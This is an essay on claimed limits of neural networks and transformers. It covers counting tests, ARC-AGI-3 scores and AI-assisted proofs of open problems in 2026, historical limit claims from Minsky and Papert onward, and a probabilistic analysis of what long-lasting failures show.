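Current models fail most persistently at a simpler task, counting identical items. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, showed 205 models rows of different lengths, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many items each row contained, without letting the models run programs. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which it gave the exact answer at most half the time.

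Every model whose capacity could be determined eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to a model's capacity and then fell abruptly. Median capacity rose only 1.6-fold across release years, while context windows grew about 80-fold.

None of the theorems about transformers predicts this result. Counting is the basic operation of C-RASP, the language that theorists use to describe what transformers learn easily. The result also depends on punctuation. One model could count to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. A general procedure for counting wouldn't be so sensitive to the separator, so these models have probably learned something narrower.

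Reasoning in writing didn't help on the whole. Dai and Fan could switch reasoning on and off for 77 models, and the median change in capacity was zero, even though the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. But when models had to track four objects through a series of swaps, reasoning helped 12 of 13 models, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold.

Dai and Fan argue that a written note helps only if the model can tie it to a place in the text. After each swap, a model can write down the new order and look for the next instruction. But in a row of identical letters, nothing marks where a partial count stopped. Kraus and colleagues' signposts solve the same problem for small transformers, and people solve it by pointing at the letters or crossing them out. A model could number each letter as it copies the row, but the two models that Dai and Fan tested failed even at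 plain copying after a few hundred items.

They also looked inside six models whose weights are public. Beyond the point where a model stopped counting correctly, a simple formula applied to its early layers still gave a number that rose with the true count, though more slowly than before. In the last layer, that number fell as the true count rose. No layer held the exact count, but some information about it survives inside the network without reaching the answer, which suggests that better training might recover part of it.

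This is good evidence of a limit on today's models when they work alone, with or without a chain of thought. The limit doesn't apply to systems that can run code, since one line of code counts the letters. It's also unclear how much the limit matters for reasoning in general. The first version of *Counting as a minimal probe of language model reliability* concluded that all models lack open-ended logical generalisation. The revised version drops that conclusion and treats the connection between counting and longer tasks as a hypothesis. In support of the hypothesis, models that count further can also complete longer tasks in measurements by the research group METR, even after adjusting for general ability. But that comparison covers only 24 models, and Dai and Fan found the link by searching through 66 benchmarks.

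### Games without instructions

Models have barely improved at counting in years, but they overcame a much broader failure within months. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the visual puzzles that François Chollet created, introduced a test made up of simple games without instructions in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games involve no language or outside knowledge. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

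The scores take into account how many actions a player needs, compared with people. They rose as follows:

| Model, with date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model select notes to carry forward. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. Neither feature gives the model information about the games.

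These settings can matter more than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game with the two settings on, while no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard setup with maximum effort.

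The lower score is the better measure of what the model can do with only its own notes, while the higher one is more relevant to what a transformer-based system can do. Responding to the results for Sol, Chollet said that general-purpose settings open to every customer are fair, but software built for the benchmark is not (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). Even the standard score is far above the March level, so the adapted setup accounts for only part of the progress.

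GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact shorthand of its own, which it used to track the situation and plan ahead. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

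These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only repeat what they have seen, because models have to discover the rules of each game during play. They are weaker evidence that models can solve problems unlike their training data, because the format has been public since March and developers could have trained their models on similar games. Dai and Fan suggest that something like this may have happened with the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, on which models released after the test did much better than earlier ones. A model trained on similar games would know the format but would still have to work out each new game. That is still generalisation, though to problems closer to the training data than the March scores might suggest.

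Many models still fail. In October 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42% and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. If these were the only models, someone might easily blame their architecture for the low scores.

### Proofs of open problems

Undisclosed training data is less of an obstacle when a test uses open mathematical problems, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has published.

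The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which has deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon each ran the code successfully that day. The next day, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

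OpenAI had published hundreds of results in October. Its models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI released the proof with a Lean version. Another October result was a method for multiplying large numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible.

Earlier, in August, just after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers had tried to work out which problems suit these models. He called the solutions extraordinarily impressive, but noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) that almost all the most famous problems that models had solved by then were solved with a counterexample, an object that shows a general claim to be false. One of the ten solutions, for instance, was the first construction of a non-sofic group, which group theorists had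 long sought. Gowers added that models could also prove difficult statements, and that his description would soon be out of date.

If models succeeded only by finding counterexamples, that would matter for the question of limits, because a system can find a counterexample by generating and testing many candidates, which might need less insight than proving a general statement. But models have now proved the Riemann hypothesis and the local smoothing conjecture, which are both general statements, so that theory no longer fits the evidence. Gowers had also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would produce far more results. Two months later, hundreds of results appeared at once, though this doesn't show that models are better at everything.

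### New theorems from known methods

A sceptic might say that these proofs only recombine known methods. This is hard to check for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody yet understands the proof well enough to say which of its ideas are new. Alpöge has not published a readable version, and the text behind the code runs to about 60,000 pages. Maksym Radziwill of New York University complained to Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof leaves that question unanswered.

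But even if the sceptic is right about the methods, making this objection means giving up most of the original claim. In the experiments with letter puzzles, small transformers failed to combine familiar parts in a new way. A system that combined known methods to settle a question that had been open for 167 years would have succeeded at the same kind of task on a much larger scale. Human mathematicians build most of their proofs from known techniques, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. The sceptic would have to make a narrower claim, such as that these systems can't invent new concepts, and the Riemann proof can't settle that until people understand it.

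A more serious reservation is that the theorems, though new, came from a familiar domain. Mathematics is well represented in training data, and developers can train models on many problems whose answers a computer can check. Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in a domain with few examples and no reliable way to check answers.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Marcus also expects GPT-6 Astra to do best where answers can be verified. Part of the gap may come from training, because a developer can automatically reward a correct proof but has no such test for a good business plan. That part would be a learnability limit that depends on the feedback, and a better way of judging open-ended work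 might reduce it. Nobody has shown that the transformer design causes the gap.

### Credit for the model and for the system

The Riemann proof came from a mathematician, a language model and a proof checker, and it isn't clear how much each contributed. Alpöge may have supplied important ideas or mainly kept the work going. Researchers can run the same model on ARC-AGI-3 in two setups and compare the scores, but they can't make such a comparison for a proof found only once.

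The checker must have been very important. A system that makes one uncaught error per million lines has about a one in 24 million chance of writing 17 million lines without an error. Lean catches such errors, including ones that the model would miss on rereading its own work. But a checker can only reject bad steps, so something else has to propose good ones, and random guessing would never produce a proof of this length. The model could also write out its reasoning at length and try again after a failure, and many copies of a model can work on different parts of a problem at once.

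None of this is evidence against the theorems about a single forward pass. A network that can't track five shuffled objects in one pass can still help prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the system runs the network an enormous number of times and stores the results between passes. The counting test is also compatible with the proof, because a system that miscounts identical letters can use a program to count them.

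If a claim about transformers covers only the network itself, a sceptic can attribute part of the success to Lean. If it covers any system with a transformer at its centre, the proof is strong evidence against it, provided that Claude is a transformer. Researchers generally assume that the leading models are transformers, but companies no longer publish full descriptions of their designs and could have added a recurrent component or some other kind of memory without announcing it. Marcus complained in September that little was known about how GPT-6 Astra works.

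Unless we know that a closed model is a transformer, neither its successes, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, nor its failures can prove what transformers are able to do. Models with public weights give clearer evidence, because anyone can inspect their architecture. So do the winning entries in this year's ARC Prize competition, which are open source and run without an internet connection. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best of them scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Researchers can take these entries apart to test which components are necessary.

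## How long earlier claims of a limit have lasted

People claimed to have found limits on neural networks long before the transformer existed. Some of these claims came with proofs and others were guesses. The most famous combined a proof, which is still correct after 57 years, with a guess that lasted 16 years.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

A perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, decides whether an image fits a pattern. It has many detectors, each of which checks some of the points in the image and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the image as a match if the total passes a threshold. Training changes only the weights. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) asked what such a machine can compute if each detector can check only a limited number of points.

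They proved that to compute the parity of *n* points, at least one detector must depend on all *n* of them. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) gives a short version of the proof. It first replaces every detector with "masks", which only check whether all the points in some set are on. Write *x* = 1 for a point that is on and *x* = 0 for one that is off. A detector that outputs 1 only when exactly one of two points is on computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂, and the product *x*₁*x*₂ is a mask that depends on both points. No mask needs to depend on more points than the detector it replaces.

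Parity depends only on how many points are on, so shuffling the points doesn't change the right answer. We can therefore average the machine's weights over every possible shuffle, and it will still be right. After averaging, all masks of the same size have the same weight. If *t* points are on, the number of masks of size *i* whose points are all on is the number of ways to choose *i* points from *t*, which is a polynomial in *t* of degree *i*. The machine's total is therefore a polynomial in *t* whose degree is at most the size of the largest mask.

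For parity, that total must be below the threshold when *t* is 0, above it when *t* is 1, below it when *t* is 2, and so on up to *n*. It must therefore cross the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a given level at most *k* times, so the largest mask must cover at least *n* points. For example, with two points the total must rise above the threshold and then fall back below it. A straight line can't do that, but the detector above gives 2*t* − *t*², which takes the values 0, 1 and 0.

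Parity requires very large weights even when a detector can see every point. Liu shows that if the total must be at least 1 for odd counts and at most 0 for even counts, then, after averaging, the weight on masks of size *M* + 1 must be at least 2^*M* in absolute value. With 30 points, the weight on the largest mask is more than 500 million.

Minsky and Papert also studied how to determine whether a figure is in one piece. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron needs detectors that each cover many hundreds of points. But a simple program that moves around the figure one step at a time can do the same task while storing only two positions. Similarly, a chain of thought lets a transformer solve problems that it can't solve in a single forward pass.

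### The guess about deeper networks

Minsky and Papert knew that a network with a large enough layer of hidden units between the input and the output could represent any rule, but nobody had a good way to train one. Near the end of the book, they gave their "intuitive judgement" that the extension to many layers was "sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting this was an important research problem. In a 1971 report for funders, they said they believed one type of network with a hidden layer could do little more than a perceptron whose detectors see only a few points.

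A hidden unit is hard to train because the examples don't specify what it should output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams solved this with backpropagation in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), and described the method again in *Nature* the following year. Backpropagation works backwards from the errors at the output, assigning each hidden unit a share of the error that depends on the strength of its connections. It requires units that respond smoothly, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has no slope for gradient descent to follow. David Parker and Yann LeCun independently developed similar methods at about the same time.

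Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks to compute parity for two to eight inputs. The typical solution had one hidden unit per input. The first came on if at least one input was on, the second if at least two were, and so on. The output added these units with alternating weights of +1 and −1, so they cancelled in pairs and left 0 if an even number of inputs were on and 1 if an odd number were. A network with four inputs learned this after seeing each of the 16 possible patterns 2,825 times.

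In this solution every hidden unit receives every input, as the 1969 theorem requires. Backpropagation therefore refuted the guess but not the theorem. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that the pessimism about multilayer learning had been "misplaced", but they had trained most of their networks on every possible input, so their results showed that hidden units could learn but gave little evidence about unfamiliar cases. They reported that on small problems the networks sometimes learned solutions that didn't generalise.

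The guess lasted 16 years, but relatively few people were trying to refute it in that time. Research on neural networks shrank in the 1970s, and many people blame the book for that. In an expanded edition in 1988, Minsky and Papert wrote that little of significance had changed. They predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would not scale up, because training would get stuck, the weights would become enormous and progress would be too slow. That prediction looked reasonable to many researchers until 2012, when a large network trained by backpropagation on over a million photographs easily won the main image recognition competition. It used far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1988.

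### Odd and even numbers

By the 1990s, psychologists were using multilayer networks as models of the mind. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, argued that the usual kinds could not generalise as people do. He trained networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers learned to copy them all. But a network trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, output 1111111110 when given 1111111111. Changing the number of hidden units, the number of layers or the learning rate didn't help. People he asked informally about a five-digit version expected the copying to continue.

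The failure follows from the equations of backpropagation. A connection changes in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input was 0 in every training example, so the connections from it never changed. The correct value for the last output was also 0 every time, so that output unit learned to give 0. Backpropagation adjusts the connections into each output unit using only that unit's error, so what the other nine output units learned about copying didn't carry over to the last one.

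Marcus also trained a network to copy both odd and even numbers and then to reverse even ones, but it still couldn't reverse odd ones. Another network learned sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", but couldn't complete "a blicket is a".

Marcus accepted that the copying network's answer was a reasonable conclusion from its data, and objected only that people would draw a different one. He also stressed that the limit was on learning, because the same network could represent the copying rule.

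The limit still holds for the networks that Marcus studied. But his argument applies only where each connection learns separately, and designs that reuse the same weights at every position already existed in the 1980s. Transformers also reuse weights, so what a transformer learns from copying the first nine digits can help it copy the tenth. It could still learn that the last digit is always 0, because that rule also fits the data. Language models also split unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, so "blicket" isn't entirely new to them.

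A failure like the original one occurs when a token really is new. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found tokens that versions of GPT-3 often couldn't repeat back. One was the Reddit username SolidGoldMagikarp, which had its own entry in the vocabulary but probably almost never appeared in the training text.

Marcus's claim has broadened since 1998. He originally defined a "training space" that contains any input whose features have each appeared somewhere in training, even if their combination is new. For example, a number ending in 1 is outside the space if every training number ended in 0. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), he described his 1998 argument as being about training distributions, outside which networks' generalisations "tend to break down".

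Multiplication shows how much the two versions differ. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right and did worse on longer ones, and Marcus concluded that such models never learn the underlying algorithm. But its training data probably included every digit in every place of a five-digit number. If so, the five-digit problems were inside the 1998 training space, and the 1998 argument doesn't predict any errors on them. The broader claim may still be true, but the evidence for it is experimental. The much smaller GPT-2 Small later mastered larger multiplications at the lengths it had trained on.

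Marcus still holds the broader view. He writes in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that neural networks have struggled with outliers for 30 years. He argues in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* for hybrids that combine neural networks with the symbolic methods of older AI. He told Communications of the ACM that approximating a function is not the same as learning it. That distinction makes his view hard to refute with test scores, because a sceptic can describe any success as a better approximation.

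### New combinations of known words

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic in this way because it operates on structured symbols. A neural network without such symbols might happen to understand both sentences, but nothing in its design would explain why the two abilities go together. Their argument was difficult to test because, if a network turned out to be systematic, they could reply that it was just another way of building a symbol system.

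Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni devised a clearer test in 2018. Their benchmark, SCAN, consists of about 20,000 simple commands that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, the network saw "jump" only as a command on its own during training, but saw other verbs in many combinations. It then had to translate commands such as "jump twice". Recurrent networks, then the standard choice for such tasks, got about 1% right at best, though they had scored above 99% when the test commands were a random sample. In another version, the test commands needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, and the best network got about 21% right.

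The "jump" result lasted about a year. In 2019, Lake trained a network on many versions of the task with the meanings of the verbs shuffled, so that memorising any one meaning was useless. The network was then almost perfect on "jump".

In 2023, Lake and Baroni did much the same with a standard transformer and compared it with people. They showed people and the model a few examples of made-up words, then asked them to interpret new combinations. People gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time and the model about 82%. The model also got more than 99% right on the "jump" test, while the same architecture did much worse without the special training. But even the specially trained model got nothing right on SCAN's longer sequences.

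A different approach had already overcome the limit on length. In 2022, researchers at Google gave a large pretrained language model 14 worked examples of how to break a command into smaller ones and build up the answer. The model got over 99% of the longer commands right, compared with 16% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. SCAN had been public for four years, so the model may have seen parts of it, but the difference between the two prompts suggests that the method mattered more. The researchers had also worked out how to divide the problem, which is a large part of solving it.

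The 2023 experiment is a good answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, at least for short commands, if they were asking whether a network without built-in symbols can combine words as systematically as people do. It doesn't answer them if they wanted the architecture itself to guarantee systematic behaviour, because the behaviour came from training designed to produce it. People's systematic behaviour may also come from training, since children get a great deal of practice at combining words.

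### Small sums and large ones

Bender and Koller's prediction that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals" lasted the shortest time of any of these claims. They based it on GPT-2's wrong answers, which Guerzhoy suggests made the model look like a simpler system that picks numbers almost at random. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, before Bender and Koller presented theirs at a conference in July. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 and also learned only from text, but it was more than 100 times larger. Given some worked examples, it correctly answered every two-digit addition, 80% of three-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones.

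Scale was enough to overcome that failure. Correct sums don't refute Bender and Koller's main argument, that a model can't learn meaning from text alone. They allowed that a model might learn meaning if it also learned from images, or from programs paired with their expected outputs.

In 2021, Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues trained transformers on 15-digit addition. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues report that none of these models could add 20-digit numbers, although the largest had 60 times as many parameters as the smallest. Adding more training examples made little difference beyond a certain point, but using longer ones helped, and models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit numbers.

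The rest of the improvement came from telling the model where each digit belongs. To add two numbers, it has to match units with units and tens with tens, but an ordinary positional encoding only gives a digit's place in the whole text. In 2024, Goldstein's group encoded each digit's place within its own number, and a model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could then add 100-digit numbers. Hanseul Cho and colleagues gave digits in the same column the same position, and went from 30 digits to 200. A Google DeepMind team went from 40 digits to 100, but found that success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

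The failure at 20 digits therefore lasted about three years. The new encodings show that the earlier failures came largely from how researchers had presented the numbers. But the encodings build in some knowledge of column addition, and they don't make a transformer reliable at every length.

### Limits that have held

People remember failed predictions much better than limits that hold, so these stories are not good evidence that every claimed limit on neural networks eventually falls. "Three plus five equals" makes a good anecdote, but people have little reason to report that a perceptron still can't compute parity when each of its detectors sees only part of the input.

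Turing's theorem about the halting problem has stood for 90 years. Michael Kearns's 1993 proof that learners can't efficiently find a hidden parity from averages still holds, and so does Hahn's 2019 proof about parity and hard attention. These results have lasted because they are proofs about precisely defined machines or methods. For the same reason, researchers can often avoid the limits by using a different machine or method.

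Unproved limits can also last, as the slow progress on Dai and Fan's counting test shows.

Selection also affects arguments about individual mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* points out that later versions of GPT quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied that newer versions were more likely to get any given example right, but that the underlying problem remained. Both could be right, because a new model can't do worse than its predecessor on a list of only the predecessor's failures, and a critic can always compile a new list from whatever the new model gets wrong. Testing whether the range of failures is shrinking requires choosing the tasks in advance and giving the same ones to each new model.

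The claims in the table below are mostly famous ones, so their average lifetime says little about how long a typical claim lasts.

| Claim | What it covered | How long it stood | What overcame or avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity needs a detector that sees every input (1969) | Perceptrons | 57 years so far | Nothing, because it is a theorem |
| Adding layers is "sterile" (1969) | Multilayer networks | 16 years | A new training method |
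| Gradient descent will not scale up (1988) | Multilayer networks | 24 years | More data and computing |
| Nothing in a network's design explains systematic thought (1988) | Networks without built-in symbols | Still disputed | Training designed to produce it, on one reading |
| Copying does not extend to a digit never seen in that place (1998) | Networks whose connections learn separately | 28 years so far | Other designs avoid it by sharing weights |
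| Networks fail on "jump twice" (2018) | Recurrent networks | About 1 year | Changed training |
| Networks fail on longer SCAN commands (2018) | Recurrent networks | 4 years | A large pretrained model and a new prompt |
| Hard attention cannot compute parity (2019) | Transformers with hard attention | 7 years so far | Soft attention avoids it |
| No pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" (2020) | Models trained only on text | Less than a year | Scale |
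| Training on 15-digit sums does not extend to 20 digits (2021) | Transformers with ordinary positional encodings | About 3 years | New positional encodings |

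## When a decade of failure is good evidence

Minsky and Papert's guess about deeper networks lasted 16 years, and their prediction that gradient descent would not scale up lasted 24. A false claim can therefore survive for more than a decade. Survival may still be evidence that a limit is real, and the argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a limit could be overcome, able researchers with strong incentives would probably have overcome it within ten years.
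2. They tried for ten years and failed.
3. So the limit probably can't be overcome.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. How strongly ten years of failure support the limit depends on how plausible the limit was before anyone tried to overcome it. Similarly, a given ticket in a fair lottery will probably lose, but we don't conclude that the lottery was rigged whenever somebody wins, because fair lotteries are much more common than rigged ones and somebody has to win.

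### How much ten years can show

Call a limit fundamental if no transformer can get past it, and surmountable otherwise. Let *q* be the probability that it is fundamental, judged before the attempts begin, and let *p* be the chance that researchers overcome a surmountable limit in any given year. After *n* years of failure, the probability that the limit is fundamental is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ).

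Suppose *q* and *p* are both 20%. Of 1,000 claimed limits, 200 are fundamental, and all of these survive. Each of the other 800 has a 0.8¹⁰ chance of surviving ten years, or about 11%, so about 86 of them survive too. Since 200 of the 286 survivors are fundamental, ten years of failure raise the probability that a limit is fundamental from 20% to 70%. If *q* were 1%, they would raise it from 1% to 9%.

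But limits that can be overcome are unlikely to be equally difficult. Suppose half have a 30% chance of being overcome each year and the other half have only a 5% chance. The average is close to 20%, but the result is very different.

| Years of failure | Fundamental | Surmountable but hard (5% a year) | Surmountable and easy (30% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
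| 20 | 58% | 42% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 70% | 30% | practically 0% |

Ten years of failure rule out nearly all the limits that are easy to prove, but most of the hard ones remain possible. It takes thirty years to reach the 70% that the simpler calculation gave after ten.

Experts are not good at estimating *p*. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls his predictions for the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate solutions to certain problems. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011. In January 2026 he expected to wait another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI published a proof that October. Gowers had not necessarily expected to live to see the answer to one of the problems that OpenAI's models solved in August.

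### What a theorem adds

A theorem usually covers an idealised model, and attempts to get around it test whether the idealisation matters. For example, Kraus and colleagues' barrier for written reasoning applies to an idealised learner. If researchers tried other training methods, encodings and formats for ten years and none got past the barrier, ordinary training would probably have much the same bias as that learner. An attempt can also succeed and show that the idealisation does matter. Hahn's theorem was about hard attention, and within three years Chiang and Cholak had computed parity with soft attention, so the restriction to hard attention was essential.

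Failed attempts cover only the methods people thought to try. A theorem can rule out a whole class of methods at once and explain why the attempts failed, which raises *q* in the calculation. If *q* rose from 20% to 50%, ten years of failure would bring the probability to 76% with the mixture of easy and hard limits, and to 90% if every surmountable limit had a 20% chance of being overcome each year.

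The theorem and the failures have to concern the same claim. A proof about a single forward pass adds little to a decade of failures by models that write out their steps. A theorem can also make later failures less informative by discouraging people from trying, as many people think *Perceptrons* did.

### The no-alternatives argument

Philosophers of science have studied a similar argument. From the 1980s, particle physicists strongly believed in the Higgs mechanism, which explains why some particles have mass, long before any experiment could test it directly. They believed in it partly because nobody had found another theory that fitted the data. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) asked whether failing to find an alternative can support a theory.

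Dawid and colleagues start from the unknown number of alternatives to a theory. If there were many, scientists would probably have found one by now, so their failure suggests that there are few, which makes the theory they did find more likely to be right. Dawid and colleagues proved that under five assumptions of this kind, failing to find an alternative always raises the probability of the theory. This holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

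The theorem shows that the probability rises, but not by how much. Dawid and colleagues also point out that failure supports another explanation, that the problem is too difficult for current science, and may support it more strongly. In the table above, this explanation appears as hard but surmountable limits. These start out twice as likely as a fundamental limit and are still more likely after ten years, though by a smaller margin.

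The original theorem assumes that the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's difficulty. Herzberg's *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a version that relaxes this assumption. The size of the effect is disputed. Menon's *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2018) argues that it is significant only if our initial beliefs about the number of alternatives are implausible. Dawid's *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) replies that the required beliefs are reasonable in a field with a record of success.

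Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, objects to inferring that a theory is probably true because it has few alternatives. He sees no reason why a theory with a hundred rivals should be more likely to be true than one with a million, unless we treat theories like lottery tickets. He also gives an example in which ruling out one of ten equally likely theories makes some of the others less likely. That example doesn't work, because he counts the same evidence twice. Ruling out the first theory makes a background assumption less likely, and he then makes a second reduction to the probabilities of the theories that imply it.

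His main objection is reasonable in physics, but it doesn't apply to limits on transformers. Here the "alternatives" are ways round the limit, and a limit is fundamental exactly when there are none, so the step he disputes is true by definition. The problem of difficulty remains, though. Researchers may fail for ten years because the only way round is very hard to find.

### Why most experts believe that P differs from NP

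P ≠ NP is probably the best example of a claim that people accept largely because attempts to refute it have long failed. In over 50 years, nobody has found a fast general method for any NP-complete problem. These problems come from scheduling, circuit design, logic and many other fields, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. People with very different training and motives have therefore been testing the same claim, often without meaning to.

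Gasarch (2019), in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, reports the third of his polls on the question, which mostly reached theoretical computer scientists.

| Poll | Respondents | Believed P ≠ NP | Share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 88% |

Most of the rise came from a fall in the number of people who said they didn't know, from 22 in 2002 to one in 2012, though *Guess Which Way?* (2024) describes it as increasing confidence. Among respondents who chose between P = NP and P ≠ NP, the balance hardly changed, so another 17 years of failure seem to have persuaded few people to switch sides. In 2019, 99% of respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem believed that P ≠ NP, a higher share than among respondents overall.

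The same experts were much less sure about factoring, the task of splitting a large number into primes. Only 62% thought that no fast method exists. One respondent, Tom Wong, thought a fast method unlikely because people had tried so hard to find one. Peter Shor, who found a fast method for quantum computers, wrote that he didn't see why ordinary computers shouldn't have one too. People have also had good reason to look for a fast factoring method, and have long done so without success, but factoring is a single problem with a special structure, and a fast method for it wouldn't solve the NP-complete problems. The experts may have been more confident about NP-complete problems partly because the attempts to solve those have been more varied.

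Theorists have also failed for over 50 years to prove that P ≠ NP, but this is little evidence that it is false. Gasarch asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine that three respected theorists had announced an answer without revealing which way it went. About 80% still bet on P ≠ NP. They had good reason to, because theorists had already shown that some of the main proof techniques could not settle the question, so a proof would have been hard to find even if the statement was true.

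That was a sensible way to treat the missing proof. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that VP ≠ VNP, the arithmetic version of P ≠ NP, had resisted proof from the late 1970s until the AI proofs of November 23, 2026. Two days after those proofs, he wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

### Multiplying faster than anyone thought possible

The school method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps. *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026) reports that mathematicians believed for millennia that nothing was faster, until a 23-year-old student found a better method in 1960. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n* log *n* log log *n* steps. According to Quanta Magazine, they also conjectured that the best possible method would take *n* log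 *n* steps. Nobody found anything significantly faster than their method for more than three decades, according to Communications of the ACM. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached *n* log *n* in 2019.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm for multiplying integers whose step count grows slightly more slowly than *n* log *n*. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that experts had widely believed *n* log *n* to be optimal. He adds that, unlike this one, most of the other astonishing results in the release "were at least supposed to be true".

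The new bound is *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε), where ε is 2⁻¹⁸² in the first version. For numbers of a billion bits, (log *n*)^ε differs from 1 only from about the 55th decimal place. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. Harvey argues that the value of ε is irrelevant and that the improvement is enormous compared with earlier ones, because even a tiny power of log *n* eventually outgrows all their gains. Both are right, so a claim that multiplication has a limit has to specify whether it concerns practical speed or growth as *n* tends to infinity.

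Fifty-five years of failure was weaker evidence than it looked, because for most of that time people were still trying to reach *n* log *n*. Nobody had an algorithm that fast to improve on until 2019. The new method builds on Harvey and van der Hoeven's, and Harvey suspects that very few people understand all the details of theirs. Anyone who believed the bound was optimal also had little reason to try to beat it. There may have been almost no serious attempts.

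Several other long failures ended within two months.

| What nobody had managed to do | Approximate length of failure | Is it possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply *n*-digit numbers in fewer than *n* log *n* steps | 55 years | Yes |
| Compute a Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, in fewer than *n* log *n* steps | 60 years | Yes, in about *n*√(log *n*) steps, but no fewer |
| Solve the logic problem 3SAT in less than exponential time | 50 years | Yes, but only just |
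| Multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers in close to *n*² steps | 57 years | No, the best possible is about *n*^2.25 |
| Compute the permanent with arithmetic circuits of polynomial size | Nearly 50 years | No, because VP ≠ VNP |

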